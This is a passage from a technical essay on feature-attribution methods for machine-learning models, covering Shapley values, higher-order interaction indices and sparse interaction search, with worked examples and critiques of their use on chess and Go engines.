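Each switch adds 1 when it comes first in the order and subtracts 1 when it comes second, so its average contribution is 0. The attributions correctly add up to 0, but removing either switch from the full coalition turns the light on.

A zero attribution therefore doesn't prove that a feature never affects the model's output, and a developer who deletes the feature for that reason could change the output. Bordt and von Luxburg give the same warning for larger models, where a feature can take part in many interactions whose positive and negative contributions cancel. A reader of an ordinary SHAP chart can't tell such a feature from one the model ignores.

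### Adding numbers for pairs

One remedy is to give numbers to small groups of features as well as to single features. The order of an explanation is the size of the largest group that gets a number. At order two, an explanation of 14 features has 14 individual numbers and 91 pair numbers, 105 in all.

Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values begin with a quantity from game theory, the Shapley interaction index. For a pair, it averages the interaction between $i$ and $j$ over all the boards without them:

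$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

With three pieces, there are two such boards, each with a weight of ½. A and B interact by 6 pawns without C and by 0 with C, so their index is 3. A and C interact by 0 without B and by −6 with B, so their index is −3, and the same holds for B and C.

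These three indices can't simply go next to the Shapley values, which already sum to the output. At order two, each feature therefore gives up half of every pair index it takes part in:

$$\phi_i^{(2)} = \phi_i - \tfrac12 \sum_{j \ne i} I_{ij}$$

A and B stay at 4 because the two indices for each cancel, and C goes from −7 to −4. The six numbers, A 4, B 4, C −4, AB 3, AC −3 and BC −3, sum to 1. Higher orders repeat the adjustment with coefficients that preserve the total. When the order reaches the number of features, the n-Shapley values are the interaction effects, and the explanation is right on every board.

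The Shapley-Taylor index, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, distributes interaction effects differently. Each group below the chosen order keeps its own effect unchanged. The effect of any group above that order is split equally among the groups of the chosen order within it, and added to their own effects. For the invented position at order two, A, B and C keep 3, 3 and −5. The trio's −6 is split into −2 for each pair, which gives AB 4, AC −2 and BC −2. The name comes from the Taylor series in calculus, which also collects everything beyond a certain order in a last term.

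Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start instead from the regression behind Kernel SHAP. They add a coefficient for every pair, or for every group up to the chosen order, and keep the same weights, including the exact fit on the empty and full boards. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives a compact formula for the result. For a group $S$ of size $s$ and an explanation of order $k$,

$$\phi_S = m(S) + (-1)^{k-s}\binom{k+s-1}{s-1} \sum_{T \supset S,\ |T|>k} \frac{\binom{|T|-s-1}{k-s}}{\binom{|T|+k-1}{k}}\,m(T)$$

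At order two with three features, a trio's effect enters each single number with a factor of −1/6 and each pair number with a factor of ½. An effect of −6 therefore adds 1 to each piece and subtracts 3 from each pair, and the result equals the n-Shapley values:

| Pieces | Engine | Shapley values | n-Shapley and Faith-Shap, order two | Shapley-Taylor, order two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
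| A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −4 | −5 |
| A, B | 12 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| A, C | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 |
| B, C | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum of squared errors** | | **24** | **6** | **12** |

Adding a number for each pair reduces the squared error from 24 to 6, and the largest error from 4 pawns to 1. No explanation of order two can remove the remaining error, because it gives the trio an effect of zero, while the engine's effect for the trio is −6. The explanation's errors must therefore add up to at least 6 pawns in absolute size. Faith-Shap spreads this error over six boards, and Shapley-Taylor puts 2 pawns of it on each of the three boards with two pieces.

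### Which boards each method gets right

All three methods have an exact sum, so they always match the model on the full board. Shapley-Taylor is also exact on every coalition smaller than its order, which at order two means each piece alone with the kings. Exactness on these boards is an odd goal in chess, because they are the furthest from the actual position. A program could instead run the same construction backwards from the full board, which would make the explanation exact for the removal of any single piece.

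Faith-Shap is guaranteed to match the model only when all features are present or all are absent, but it has the lowest weighted squared error on the other subsets. The n-Shapley values always add up to the model's output, and at the highest order they match the model on every subset. With enough features, they differ from Faith-Shap. For example, if four features have a joint effect of 1 and no other effects, the n-Shapley values of order two are −1/4 for each feature and 1/3 for each pair. At the same order, Faith-Shap gives −1/5 and 3/10, and Shapley-Taylor gives 0 and 1/6.

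Tsai and colleagues show that efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null player axiom no longer single out one method once they are extended to groups, so these axioms alone can't settle the choice between Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) sets out what each method adds to obtain uniqueness. Shapley-Taylor requires that smaller groups get no part of a larger group's effect, and Faith-Shap requires that the numbers solve a least-squares problem. Anyone who relied on a uniqueness theorem to justify SHAP therefore has to choose an additional requirement for interactions.

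Tsai and colleagues illustrate a drawback of Shapley-Taylor's rule with an example in which 11 people share a task. One person alone produces nothing. A group of two or more produces 1 unit per person but loses 0.2 for every pair in it, because pairs sometimes fail to cooperate. Five or six people produce 3 units, while all 11 produce 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. At order two, Shapley-Taylor gives zero to every person and every pair, even though smaller groups produce up to 3 units. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair about −0.19, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to build the example.

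Dhamdhere and colleagues give a counterexample that works the other way. Their model is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$, with each feature 0 or 1. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair $c/3$. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$, and subtracting half of that from the Shapley value of each feature in the pair leaves every feature with $1 - c/6$. (They print $1 - c/3$, but that doesn't give the right total.) With $c = 12$, each feature gets −1 although it never lowers the output. Faith-Shap gives the same values when there are three features, so it has the same fault here.

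These methods are all consistent with the ordinary attributions. Splitting each pair's number equally between its two features turns all three lists back into 4, 4 and −7. This always happens because the resulting numbers satisfy Shapley's original axioms, which only the Shapley value satisfies.

### Models that are already sums

Some models consist of low-order terms by design. A generalized additive model, or GAM, adds up one curve per feature:

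$$f(x) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

The curves can have any shape, so the effect of age might rise until 50 and then fall. A GAM of order two also has terms that depend on two features.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, under the marginal rule for absence, an explanation whose order is at least that of the GAM recovers the model's terms exactly. This holds for n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, which all give the same numbers in that case. For a GAM without interactions, ordinary Shapley values are enough. Each feature's attribution then depends only on that feature's value, and plotting one against the other for many inputs reproduces the model's curve for that feature. When Bordt and von Luxburg plotted Kernel SHAP estimates for a trained GAM, the points lay almost exactly on the curve.

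Under the conditional rule, the theorem needs independent features. Take $f = x_1 + x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Knowing $x_1$ alone gives an expected output of $(1+\rho)x_1$, and likewise for $x_2$, so the pair has an interaction effect of

$$(x_1 + x_2) - (1+\rho)x_1 - (1+\rho)x_2 = -\rho\,(x_1 + x_2)$$

The model is purely additive, so this interaction comes entirely from the data. The output scale can also create interactions, so a GAM that is additive in log odds is generally not additive in probabilities.

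Bordt and von Luxburg also measure how much a model relies on interactions by averaging the number of features in each group, weighted by the absolute size of the group's effect. For the invented position, this gives (3 + 3 + 5 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 6) / 23, or about 1.8. Among the classifiers they trained, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by looking up similar training examples, had very high values but tended to be less accurate than a plain GAM. A model that relies heavily on interactions is therefore not necessarily better, nor is it necessarily hard to understand, since a prediction based on a few similar cases is easy to follow.

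### Why large interaction effects are hard to measure

Exact pair numbers for a position with 14 removable pieces require the same 16,384 evaluations as exact Shapley values, so a chess program that has already computed one can show the other without consulting the engine again. The difficulty is accuracy. The effect of a group of $s$ pieces adds and subtracts $2^s$ coalition values. If each value has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the effect has a standard deviation of

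$$2^{s/2}\,\sigma$$

If the error is 2 percentage points per board, the error of an interaction term is 4 points for a pair of pieces and 256 points for all 14, on a scale from 0 to 100. With the same error per board, the error of a Shapley value is only about 0.3 points.

Bordt and von Luxburg found a similar problem under the marginal rule, where every coalition value is an average over data. They used a checkerboard function whose only effect was an interaction among a known number of features. With enough data, they could estimate a three-feature interaction precisely, but for seven features they could only detect the interaction reliably, because measuring its size would have required a prohibitive number of samples. Too little data also produced spurious effects for smaller groups of features.

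### Searching for the few that matter

The invented position has only five nonzero interaction effects, and these five numbers reproduce the model's output on all eight boards. The order-two explanation has six numbers and is wrong on six boards. If most effects are close to zero, listing only the large ones, however many features each involves, can be both shorter and more accurate than listing every pair.

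*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. In one example, a film review contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word one number assign positive attributions to "never" and "fails", although hiding "never" alone turns the predicted sentiment negative. SPEX reports a joint effect for the two words. A 100-word text has about 75 million groups of five words, too many to check one by one.

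SPEX searches with a Fourier transform, which writes the coalition values as

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T)$$

The coefficient $F(T)$ is added if $S$ contains an even number of $T$'s members and subtracted if it contains an odd number. Kang and colleagues prefer these coefficients to interaction effects because noise in the outputs doesn't build up in them. They choose which words to hide so that the outputs combine many coefficients into a few sums. If a sum contains only one large coefficient $F(T)$, they can identify $T$'s members from how the coefficient's sign changes under further patterns of hidden words. They decode these changes with an error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels.

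This works for inputs with about 1,000 features, but even 100 features take about 20,000 runs of the model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten. They noticed that large interactions usually come with large interactions among their subsets. In their tests, when a group had one of the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the groups made by dropping one member did too. Boosted decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains them on the model's outputs for partly hidden inputs and computes the coefficients from the trees. In two tasks, keeping about 200 coefficients preserved the accuracy of the full set.

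Butler and colleagues score an explanation by how well it predicts the model's outputs when random sets of features are hidden. The score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. On the invented position, the Shapley values score 0.87 and the order-two explanation 0.97. On long texts, ProxySPEX scored roughly 15% to 25% higher than the best explanation with one number per word. Butler and colleagues also note that SHAP could score below zero in such tests. But random hiding removes about half of the words, so a high score mostly reflects accuracy on inputs far from the original. The fitting of SPEX and ProxySPEX doesn't require an exact match on the original text, so both give up local accuracy.

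The light with two switches is difficult for ProxySPEX. Its only nonzero Fourier coefficients are ½ for the empty group and −½ for the pair. Neither switch has a coefficient of its own, so a tree gains nothing by splitting on either switch first. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that ProxySPEX does poorly on functions with this structure. A function with few interaction effects also doesn't necessarily have few Fourier coefficients. The invented position has five interaction effects and eight Fourier coefficients.

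The same coefficients explain why the Shapley value misses the interaction between the switches. It depends only on the coefficients of groups with an odd number of members, so the pair's −½ doesn't affect either attribution. Modelling interactions can still improve estimates of Shapley values, even when the reader never sees those interactions. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) fits only odd groups and uses ProxySPEX to select the important ones. With enough model evaluations, it is more accurate than earlier estimators. *PolySHAP* (2026) also improves Shapley estimates by adding interaction terms to the Kernel SHAP regression.

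For people who want the interactions, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP. The method approximates the model with boosted trees, calculates the trees' interactions exactly, and then estimates a correction for what the trees got wrong. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX and a regression-based method across 54 datasets, and without the correction it can handle more than 1,000 features. Many of the models tested were boosted trees, which could favour ProxySHAP, but it also had lower errors on other kinds of model.

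The correction helps less as groups get larger. For $n$ features and order $k$, the bound on its variance grows with $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of evaluations. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of evaluations is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. The starting position in chess, with 30 removable pieces, is just past that limit. In their experiments, the correction helped for medium-sized problems only above 10,000 evaluations, which would take about 17 minutes at a tenth of a second per board.

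### Can people read them?

Pair numbers are easy to misread because they can include effects that involve other pieces. The order-two explanation of the invented position gives A and C an interaction of −3, which is a share of the block involving all three pieces. It doesn't mean that C makes A 3 pawns less valuable, since C doesn't affect A's value when B is off the board.

The sign of an interaction is also ambiguous. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch, 2022) follows the usual convention of calling two features redundant if their interaction index is negative and complementary if it is positive. Suppose two defenders are worth 1 pawn each, and still 1 together because either is enough. Their interaction is −1. Now suppose a white piece is worth 1 pawn until a black piece, which has no other effect, shuts it in. That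 interaction is also −1, but the two pieces aren't substitutes. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) makes this objection to interaction indices in general. It proposes categories that distinguish substitution from one feature switching off another, and that show when a feature's effect has changed direction.

Even experts find interaction displays hard to understand. In a user study reported in *FINCH* (2025), all the participants had a lot of experience with machine learning, and all of them struggled with the display of interaction effects, though three eventually felt they understood it. The developers of the software package *shapiq* (2024) warn that showing higher-order interactions may overload people with information and lead them to misread the explanation. Butler and colleagues also concede that interactions are harder to take in than single attributions.

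A chart of 105 numbers would probably not help a chess player, but a short list might, such as "A and B gain 6 pawns by attacking together, and C takes those 6 away." This list shows which pieces are involved, how much the attack is worth and why removing C would matter so much, which a player can't learn from 4, 4 and −7. A program could list the few largest effects and combine the rest into one remainder, so that the total still matches the engine's score. How short the list can be depends on the position, and a large remainder would mean that a few interactions don't account for the evaluation.

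## Attributions on chess and Go boards

Researchers have tried attributions on real chess and Go positions. In chess they have mostly given each piece one number, and in Go they have looked for groups of stones that matter together.

Spinnato picked chess positions that illustrate familiar themes, so the examples show what attributions can reveal but not how often they do. The study included no controlled test with players.

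### A white pawn that helps Black

In one position, White has a queen on a8, a rook on f3, a pawn on f4 and the king on c4. Black has a queen on g1, a rook on d7, pawns on e6, e7, g6 and g7, and the king on f7. White is to move but has only a 3.1% chance of winning. Spinnato reports an attribution of −0.16 for the white pawn, so it counts against White more than any of the four black pawns, whose attributions range from −0.03 to −0.09.

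The pawn does harm because it stands between White's rook and Black's king. Without it, Black is in checkmate because the rook gives check, White's queen covers the back rank, and Black's own pawns fill the king's other escape squares. The removal protocol gives Black the turn on such a board, and Black has no legal move.

The pawn's removal effect is therefore about −0.97, six times its attribution. The attribution is smaller because it averages over many boards where the pawn blocks nothing. In half of all orders, for instance, the pawn is added before the rook. The mate also depends on White's queen and all four black pawns, so the relation involves seven pieces. A player who sees −0.16 gets a useful hint that something is wrong with this pawn, but has to find the other six pieces unaided. White can't act on the hint directly, because the pawn can leave the f-file only by capturing.

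### Better pieces or better pawns?

Three other positions compare one white piece with one black piece, with the same number of pawns on each side. In the first, White's bishop switches from one side of the board to the other until Black's knight can't keep up and Black loses a pawn. In the second, Black's knight is stronger than White's bishop because White's own pawns block the bishop. In the third, each side has a rook, but pawns restrict Black's.

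The table shows the size of each attribution, counted in favour of the piece's own side. The last column is the total attribution for the winning side's pawns minus the total for the losing side's.

| Position | Stronger piece | Weaker piece | Difference | Difference between pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop against knight | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Knight against bishop | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
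| Free rook against trapped rook | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Spinnato interprets these attributions as confirming the usual chess explanation, and they rank each pair of pieces in the expected order. But about two thirds of the winning side's advantage goes to its pawns in the first two positions, and about half does in the third. Perhaps those pawns are better placed. They may also get more credit because they share so many boards with a dominant piece. In the first two positions, it is also the winning side's turn, and since the turn isn't a feature, its value goes to the pieces. The attributions alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

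The black rook stands on b5, where it can reach only four squares, and White guards three of them. A reader who compares 0.32 with 0.56 still has to notice the pawns that confine the rook. The 0.32 also reflects little of the rook's effect in this position. White's winning chance is already 97.5%, so removing the rook could add at most 2.5 percentage points. Nearly all of the 0.32 comes from other boards, including ones where the pawns around the rook are gone and it can move freely.

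### Pins, kings and puzzles

One of the positions contains two pins. Spinnato reports that the black queen ranks as the worst piece and the white bishop as the second best, and suggests that this could help a novice see that the bishop pins the queen. White's queen scores only about as much as the bishop, which Spinnato reads as a sign of the second pin.

But a queen can score badly for other reasons. A pin also depends on the piece behind the pinned one, and when that piece is a king, it has no attribution. The best move in this position is a king move, Kh8, after which White's queen can mate on c8.

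A king move is also best in a position from a 2015 game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov. The attributions highlight Black's advanced pawn on d3, without which White mates on several of the reduced boards. They can't highlight the king, because an engine can't evaluate a board without one. Even if it could, the result would measure the value of having the king on the board, while the player needs to know the value of moving it to g1.

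Spinnato also suggests using attributions to solve puzzles. In one mate in two, White has a queen, rook, knight and pawn against a single rook. The knight gets a small attribution, so the solver might concentrate on the other pieces. This is risky because White should win easily without the knight, so the knight has little effect on White's winning chance even if the fastest mate depends on it. A solver would need attributions for a different output, such as the number of moves to mate.

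The last comparison uses a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero both evaluate the position as better for White, but Spinnato finds that White's rook on f6 is much more important than Black's queen on h8 in Stockfish's evaluation, while the two pieces are about equally important in Leela's.

This may be a real difference in how the engines evaluate the position. It could also arise because their scores convert differently into winning chances, or because one engine is less reliable on boards with many pieces missing. The comparison includes no estimate of sampling error. Running both engines on the position without the rook, and then without the queen, would be a simple check of whether their evaluations of the actual board differ.

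### Twelve million removal effects

To train and test the networks in *PAWN*, Tang and colleagues used Stockfish 17 to calculate more than 12 million removal effects in 533,540 positions. They describe this measure as Spinnato's, although Spinnato uses Shapley values.

The best network that received only a piece's type, colour and square had an average error of 77.99 centipawns on games held back from training. Adding a summary of the whole board cut the error by 16%, to 65.45 centipawns.

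For example, without the board, a network has to give a black bishop on g7 the same value, −539 centipawns, in two different positions. With the board, it gives −453 when the bishop faces a solid chain of white pawns and −950 when the bishop supports an attack.

The error of the network without the board summary is a better guide to how much a piece's value depends on the rest of the board than the 16% reduction is. If that network learned the typical value of each piece on each square, actual values differ from the typical ones by 78 centipawns on average, about half the usual change in evaluation from removing a pawn in these positions. The reduction doesn't measure this dependence, because the remaining error includes everything the network with the summary failed to learn, and the summary omits even whose turn it is.

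Tang and colleagues also compared the types of piece by dividing each type's median removal effect by the pawn's. The ratios were 3.29 for knights and 3.54 for bishops, close to their traditional value of 3, but only 3.77 for rooks and 5.14 for queens, whose traditional values are 5 and 9. The suspected cause is that Stockfish now calibrates its scores to game results. A player who loses a knight is already close to losing the game, so losing a queen instead worsens the score by much less than the traditional values imply.

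If this is right, working in centipawns doesn't fully avoid the ceiling that affects winning chances. The removal effects also don't capture interactions, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Concepts as features

Features can also be concepts rather than pieces. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) used 13 chess concepts, such as material, passed pawns and king safety. Stockfish 14.1 could evaluate a position with either a handwritten formula that adds up scores for these concepts or a neural network trained on examples. Pálsson and Björnsson investigated how far the same concepts account for the network's evaluations.

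Researchers fitted linear models to a handwritten formula's and a neural network's evaluations of 100,000 chess positions. They defined the value of a coalition of concepts as the share of the variation in the evaluations that those concepts could explain. A concept's Shapley value was its average contribution to that share. Material had a Shapley value of 0.573 for the handwritten formula and 0.412 for the network, while king safety had 0.086 for the formula and 0.019 for the network.

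The network seems to evaluate danger to the king in a way that the handwritten concept doesn't capture, so the low number for king safety doesn't mean that the network ignores that danger. In positions where the two evaluations disagreed strongly, Pálsson and Björnsson found that the formula often exaggerated the danger of an attack and the network's evaluation was more realistic.

The Shapley values should sum to the share of variation that all 13 concepts explain together. For the handwritten formula they sum to 1, because the formula is a sum of these concepts. For the network they sum to 0.749, but the paper also reports that a linear combination of the concepts explains less than half of the network's variation, so the two results can't both describe the same regression.

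Concepts such as king safety can express relations among many pieces, which piece-by-piece attributions leave the reader to work out. But somebody has to define the concepts in advance, and these Shapley values describe 100,000 positions together, so they can't explain why White is ahead in one particular position.

### Groups of stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory. Stones of the same colour are identical and don't move, so a stone has no standard value like a rook's 5 points in chess. Its value depends on its position relative to the other stones, so Go is well suited to explanations based on groups of stones.

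Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, studied KataGo, a program that plays better than the best humans. They explained only its value network, which estimates White's chance of winning without searching future moves. They used the log odds of that chance as the output.

The features for each position are five white and five black stones, and all the others stay in place. Ten stones give 1,024 boards, few enough to evaluate every one. But the explanation can't include a pattern that involves any of the fixed stones. If one of the ten stones matters only because of a fixed stone next to it, the explanation attributes the effect to the first stone alone.

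Zhou and colleagues use two kinds of effect. An AND effect, like the interaction effects in the chess examples, counts only when every stone in a group is on the board, while an OR effect counts when at least one of them is. Suppose any one of three stones is enough to protect a corner worth 1 point. This can be described with a single OR effect of 1 or with seven AND effects: 1 for each stone, −1 for each pair and 1 for the trio.

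The score of a board with the stones in $T$ is then

$$v(T) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{\varnothing \ne S \subseteq T} I_{\text{and}}(S) + \sum_{S \cap T \ne \varnothing} I_{\text{or}}(S)$$

Ten stones allow 1,023 AND effects and 1,023 OR effects, but there are only 1,024 boards, so many different lists of effects reproduce every score exactly. Zhou and colleagues choose the list with the smallest total absolute size, after allowing each score to shift by up to 0.38 to absorb noise. The method guarantees a close match between the full list and the network's scores, even if no Go player could recognise the patterns in the list, but they present this match as support for the explanation.

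### Large groups that come from a levelling-off

The first results contained many strong effects for large groups, which would be hard to teach and are less likely to recur in other games. Zhou and colleagues traced these effects to the way the network's score levels off as one colour increasingly outnumbers the other. Real games nearly always have similar numbers of both colours, so the network was trained on few unbalanced boards.

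An example shows how this can produce interactions. Suppose each of White's first two stones adds 1 to the score and any further white stones add nothing. No stone has a special relation to any other, yet the formula gives an AND effect of −1 to every group of three white stones, 2 to every group of four and −3 to every group of five.

Zhou and colleagues also give a mathematical derivation, but it approximates the curve by a quadratic. A quadratic curve gives zero effect to every group of three or more stones, so the derivation doesn't work. Their diagnosis can still be right, because a curve that flattens abruptly produces large effects, as in the example.

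To correct for the levelling-off, they group the boards by how many more white than black stones they contain. They subtract the average score for each difference, then adjust the subtracted amounts to make the remaining effects as small as possible. They can also add a penalty for effects of six or more stones. After the revision, effects of large groups were much weaker. Across 50 positions, more than 90% of effects were small, compared with 80–85% in the earlier test. Some of this improvement is due to the fitting procedure itself, which is designed to make effects small.

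The correction also changes what the attributions mean. Suppose every white stone is worth exactly 1 and every black stone −1, whatever else is on the board. The average score for each difference in numbers is then the difference itself, so subtracting it leaves zero on every board, and all ten stones get zero. The full and empty boards both have equal numbers of white and black stones, so the correction subtracts the same amount from both, and the attributions sum to zero before and after. The sum therefore doesn't show that each stone's basic worth has been removed.

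Even with these steps, Zhou and colleagues usually needed 100 to 250 effects to explain one board, counting only those larger than 15% of the largest one. That is 10 to 25 numbers per stone. They considered this too many to teach, so they looked for groups of stones that appear together in many effects.

### Why a group and its members get different numbers

Giving each such group a single number requires another rule. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, extend the equal split behind the Shapley value. For a group $S$, they take every effect that involves the whole group and give $S$ a share in proportion to its size:

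$$\varphi(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{|S|}{|T|}\,\bigl[I_{\text{and}}(T) + I_{\text{or}}(T)\bigr]$$

For one stone this is the Shapley value. For a larger group it usually differs from the sum of the members' Shapley values, because those also include effects that involve only some of the group:

$$\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - \varphi(S) = \sum_{\substack{T \cap S \ne \varnothing \\ S \not\subseteq T}} \frac{|T \cap S|}{|T|}\,\bigl[I_{\text{and}}(T) + I_{\text{or}}(T)\bigr]$$

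In the invented chess position with white attackers A and B and black blocker C, using AND effects only, the group of A and B gets all 6 pawns of the attack and two thirds of the block's −6, for a total of 2. The Shapley values of A and B sum to 8, which is 6 higher because they also include the 3 pawns that each attacker is worth alone.

Zheng and colleagues present this as an explanation for a familiar problem, which is that results change when someone treats several features as one. But merging features gives a third number. If A and B always enter and leave the board together, the Shapley value of the merged feature is

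$$\tfrac12(12 - 0) + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - (-5)\bigr) = 9$$

It exceeds 8 because C now shares the block with one feature instead of two, so C's share is half instead of a third. This difference comes entirely from an effect involving the whole group. The theorem correctly accounts for the gap between 8 and 2 but not the gap between 8 and 9.

The group's number also depends on how the method divides the scores between AND and OR effects. Suppose either of two defenders is enough to save 1 point. With AND effects, each defender has an effect of 1 and the pair has an effect of −1, so the group gets −1. With a single OR effect, the group gets 1. Both descriptions give the same coalition values and a Shapley value of ½ for each defender. Searching for the smallest total picks the OR effect here, which seems the more natural description, but when two descriptions have nearly equal totals, the choice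 between them could reverse a group's sign.

Zheng and colleagues also measure whether a group works as a unit. They split each member's Shapley value into the part from effects that involve the whole group and the part from all other effects. The score is the size of the first part divided by the sum of the two sizes.

In a test on neural networks trained to reproduce 20 functions with known interactions, the score averaged 0.944 for groups that the interactions always included whole, 0.471 for groups that some interactions included whole and others only in part, and 0.031 for groups that they included only in part. The networks had evidently learned the interactions, and the score recovered them. But the test sorted groups by the same criterion that the score measures, so it can't show that high-scoring groups would make sense to a player.

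This score can also be low for a real pattern when the pattern's effects oppose each other. For A and B in the invented position, the attack and the block nearly cancel in each attacker's share, leaving 1 pawn out of a Shapley value of 4, so the score is only 0.25. Another of their measures uses the sizes of the effects before they cancel and gives 0.625.

### What the Go players recognised

Zhou and colleagues marked 50 groups with guidance from professional Go players and asked the players what they thought of the results. The players recognised some of the results. In one position, adding a certain white stone to a group lowered the group's number, and the players agreed that the stone was a low-value move.

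That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison doesn't measure what the added stone contributes. In the invented position, A alone gets 4, and the group of A and B gets 2. The same reasoning would make B a low-value addition, although adding B helps White on every board. The number falls because adding a stone to a group removes the group's credit for every effect that doesn't involve that stone.

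Other results puzzled the players. They couldn't explain why, in one position, stones 6, 7 and 8 together got 1.00, in White's favour, while stones 3, 6 and 7 got −1.15, in Black's. The players also co-wrote the paper, so neither their agreement nor their confusion is an independent check.

Zheng and colleagues later hired five expert players to look at more positions. The experts excluded groups of more than six stones, which they thought were probably noise. Some of the remaining groups again didn't fit the experts' intuition, but the experts reported learning something new from the patterns. The researchers suggest that the network has picked up long-term regularities from far more games than a person could play.

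That is possible, since KataGo is much stronger than any human player. The puzzling numbers could also come from boards with stones missing that would never occur in a game, from the correction for imbalance, or from the choice between AND and OR effects. One test would be to look for the same group in new positions and check whether KataGo's evaluation changes as the pattern predicts. If players then used the pattern to choose better moves, that would be much stronger evidence than their impression of having learned something.

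### Pieces or patterns?

Single numbers have an advantage in chess because players already know roughly what each piece is worth. Players quickly notice a pawn that hurts its own side or a rook worth much less than its counterpart. Go stones have no such standard values, so the case for patterns is stronger there.

Patterns come closer than single numbers to explaining why a piece matters. From a score of −0.16 on the f4 pawn, a player learns only that the pawn is worth looking at, whereas the pattern "this pawn blocks the rook's check" describes what the pawn does. But it takes a lot of work to derive such a pattern from a network's scores. The Go studies still needed at least 100 effects for ten stones, and they involved several choices that, if made differently, could have produced different patterns from the same scores.

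A chess program could combine the two by using attributions to find a surprising piece, then testing boards close to the actual one to find which pieces it interacts with. For the pawn on f4, it could remove each of the other eight pieces in turn and measure how much the effect of removing the pawn changes. This takes 18 boards, compared with 512 for all the coalitions. The pawn should stop being harmful when the rook is gone, so the program could report the rook as the reason.

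It is an open question whether players would learn more from this than from the attributions alone. To test this fairly, researchers could show some players the engine's score, others the attributions, and others a few named patterns, then ask all of them to judge new positions without help.
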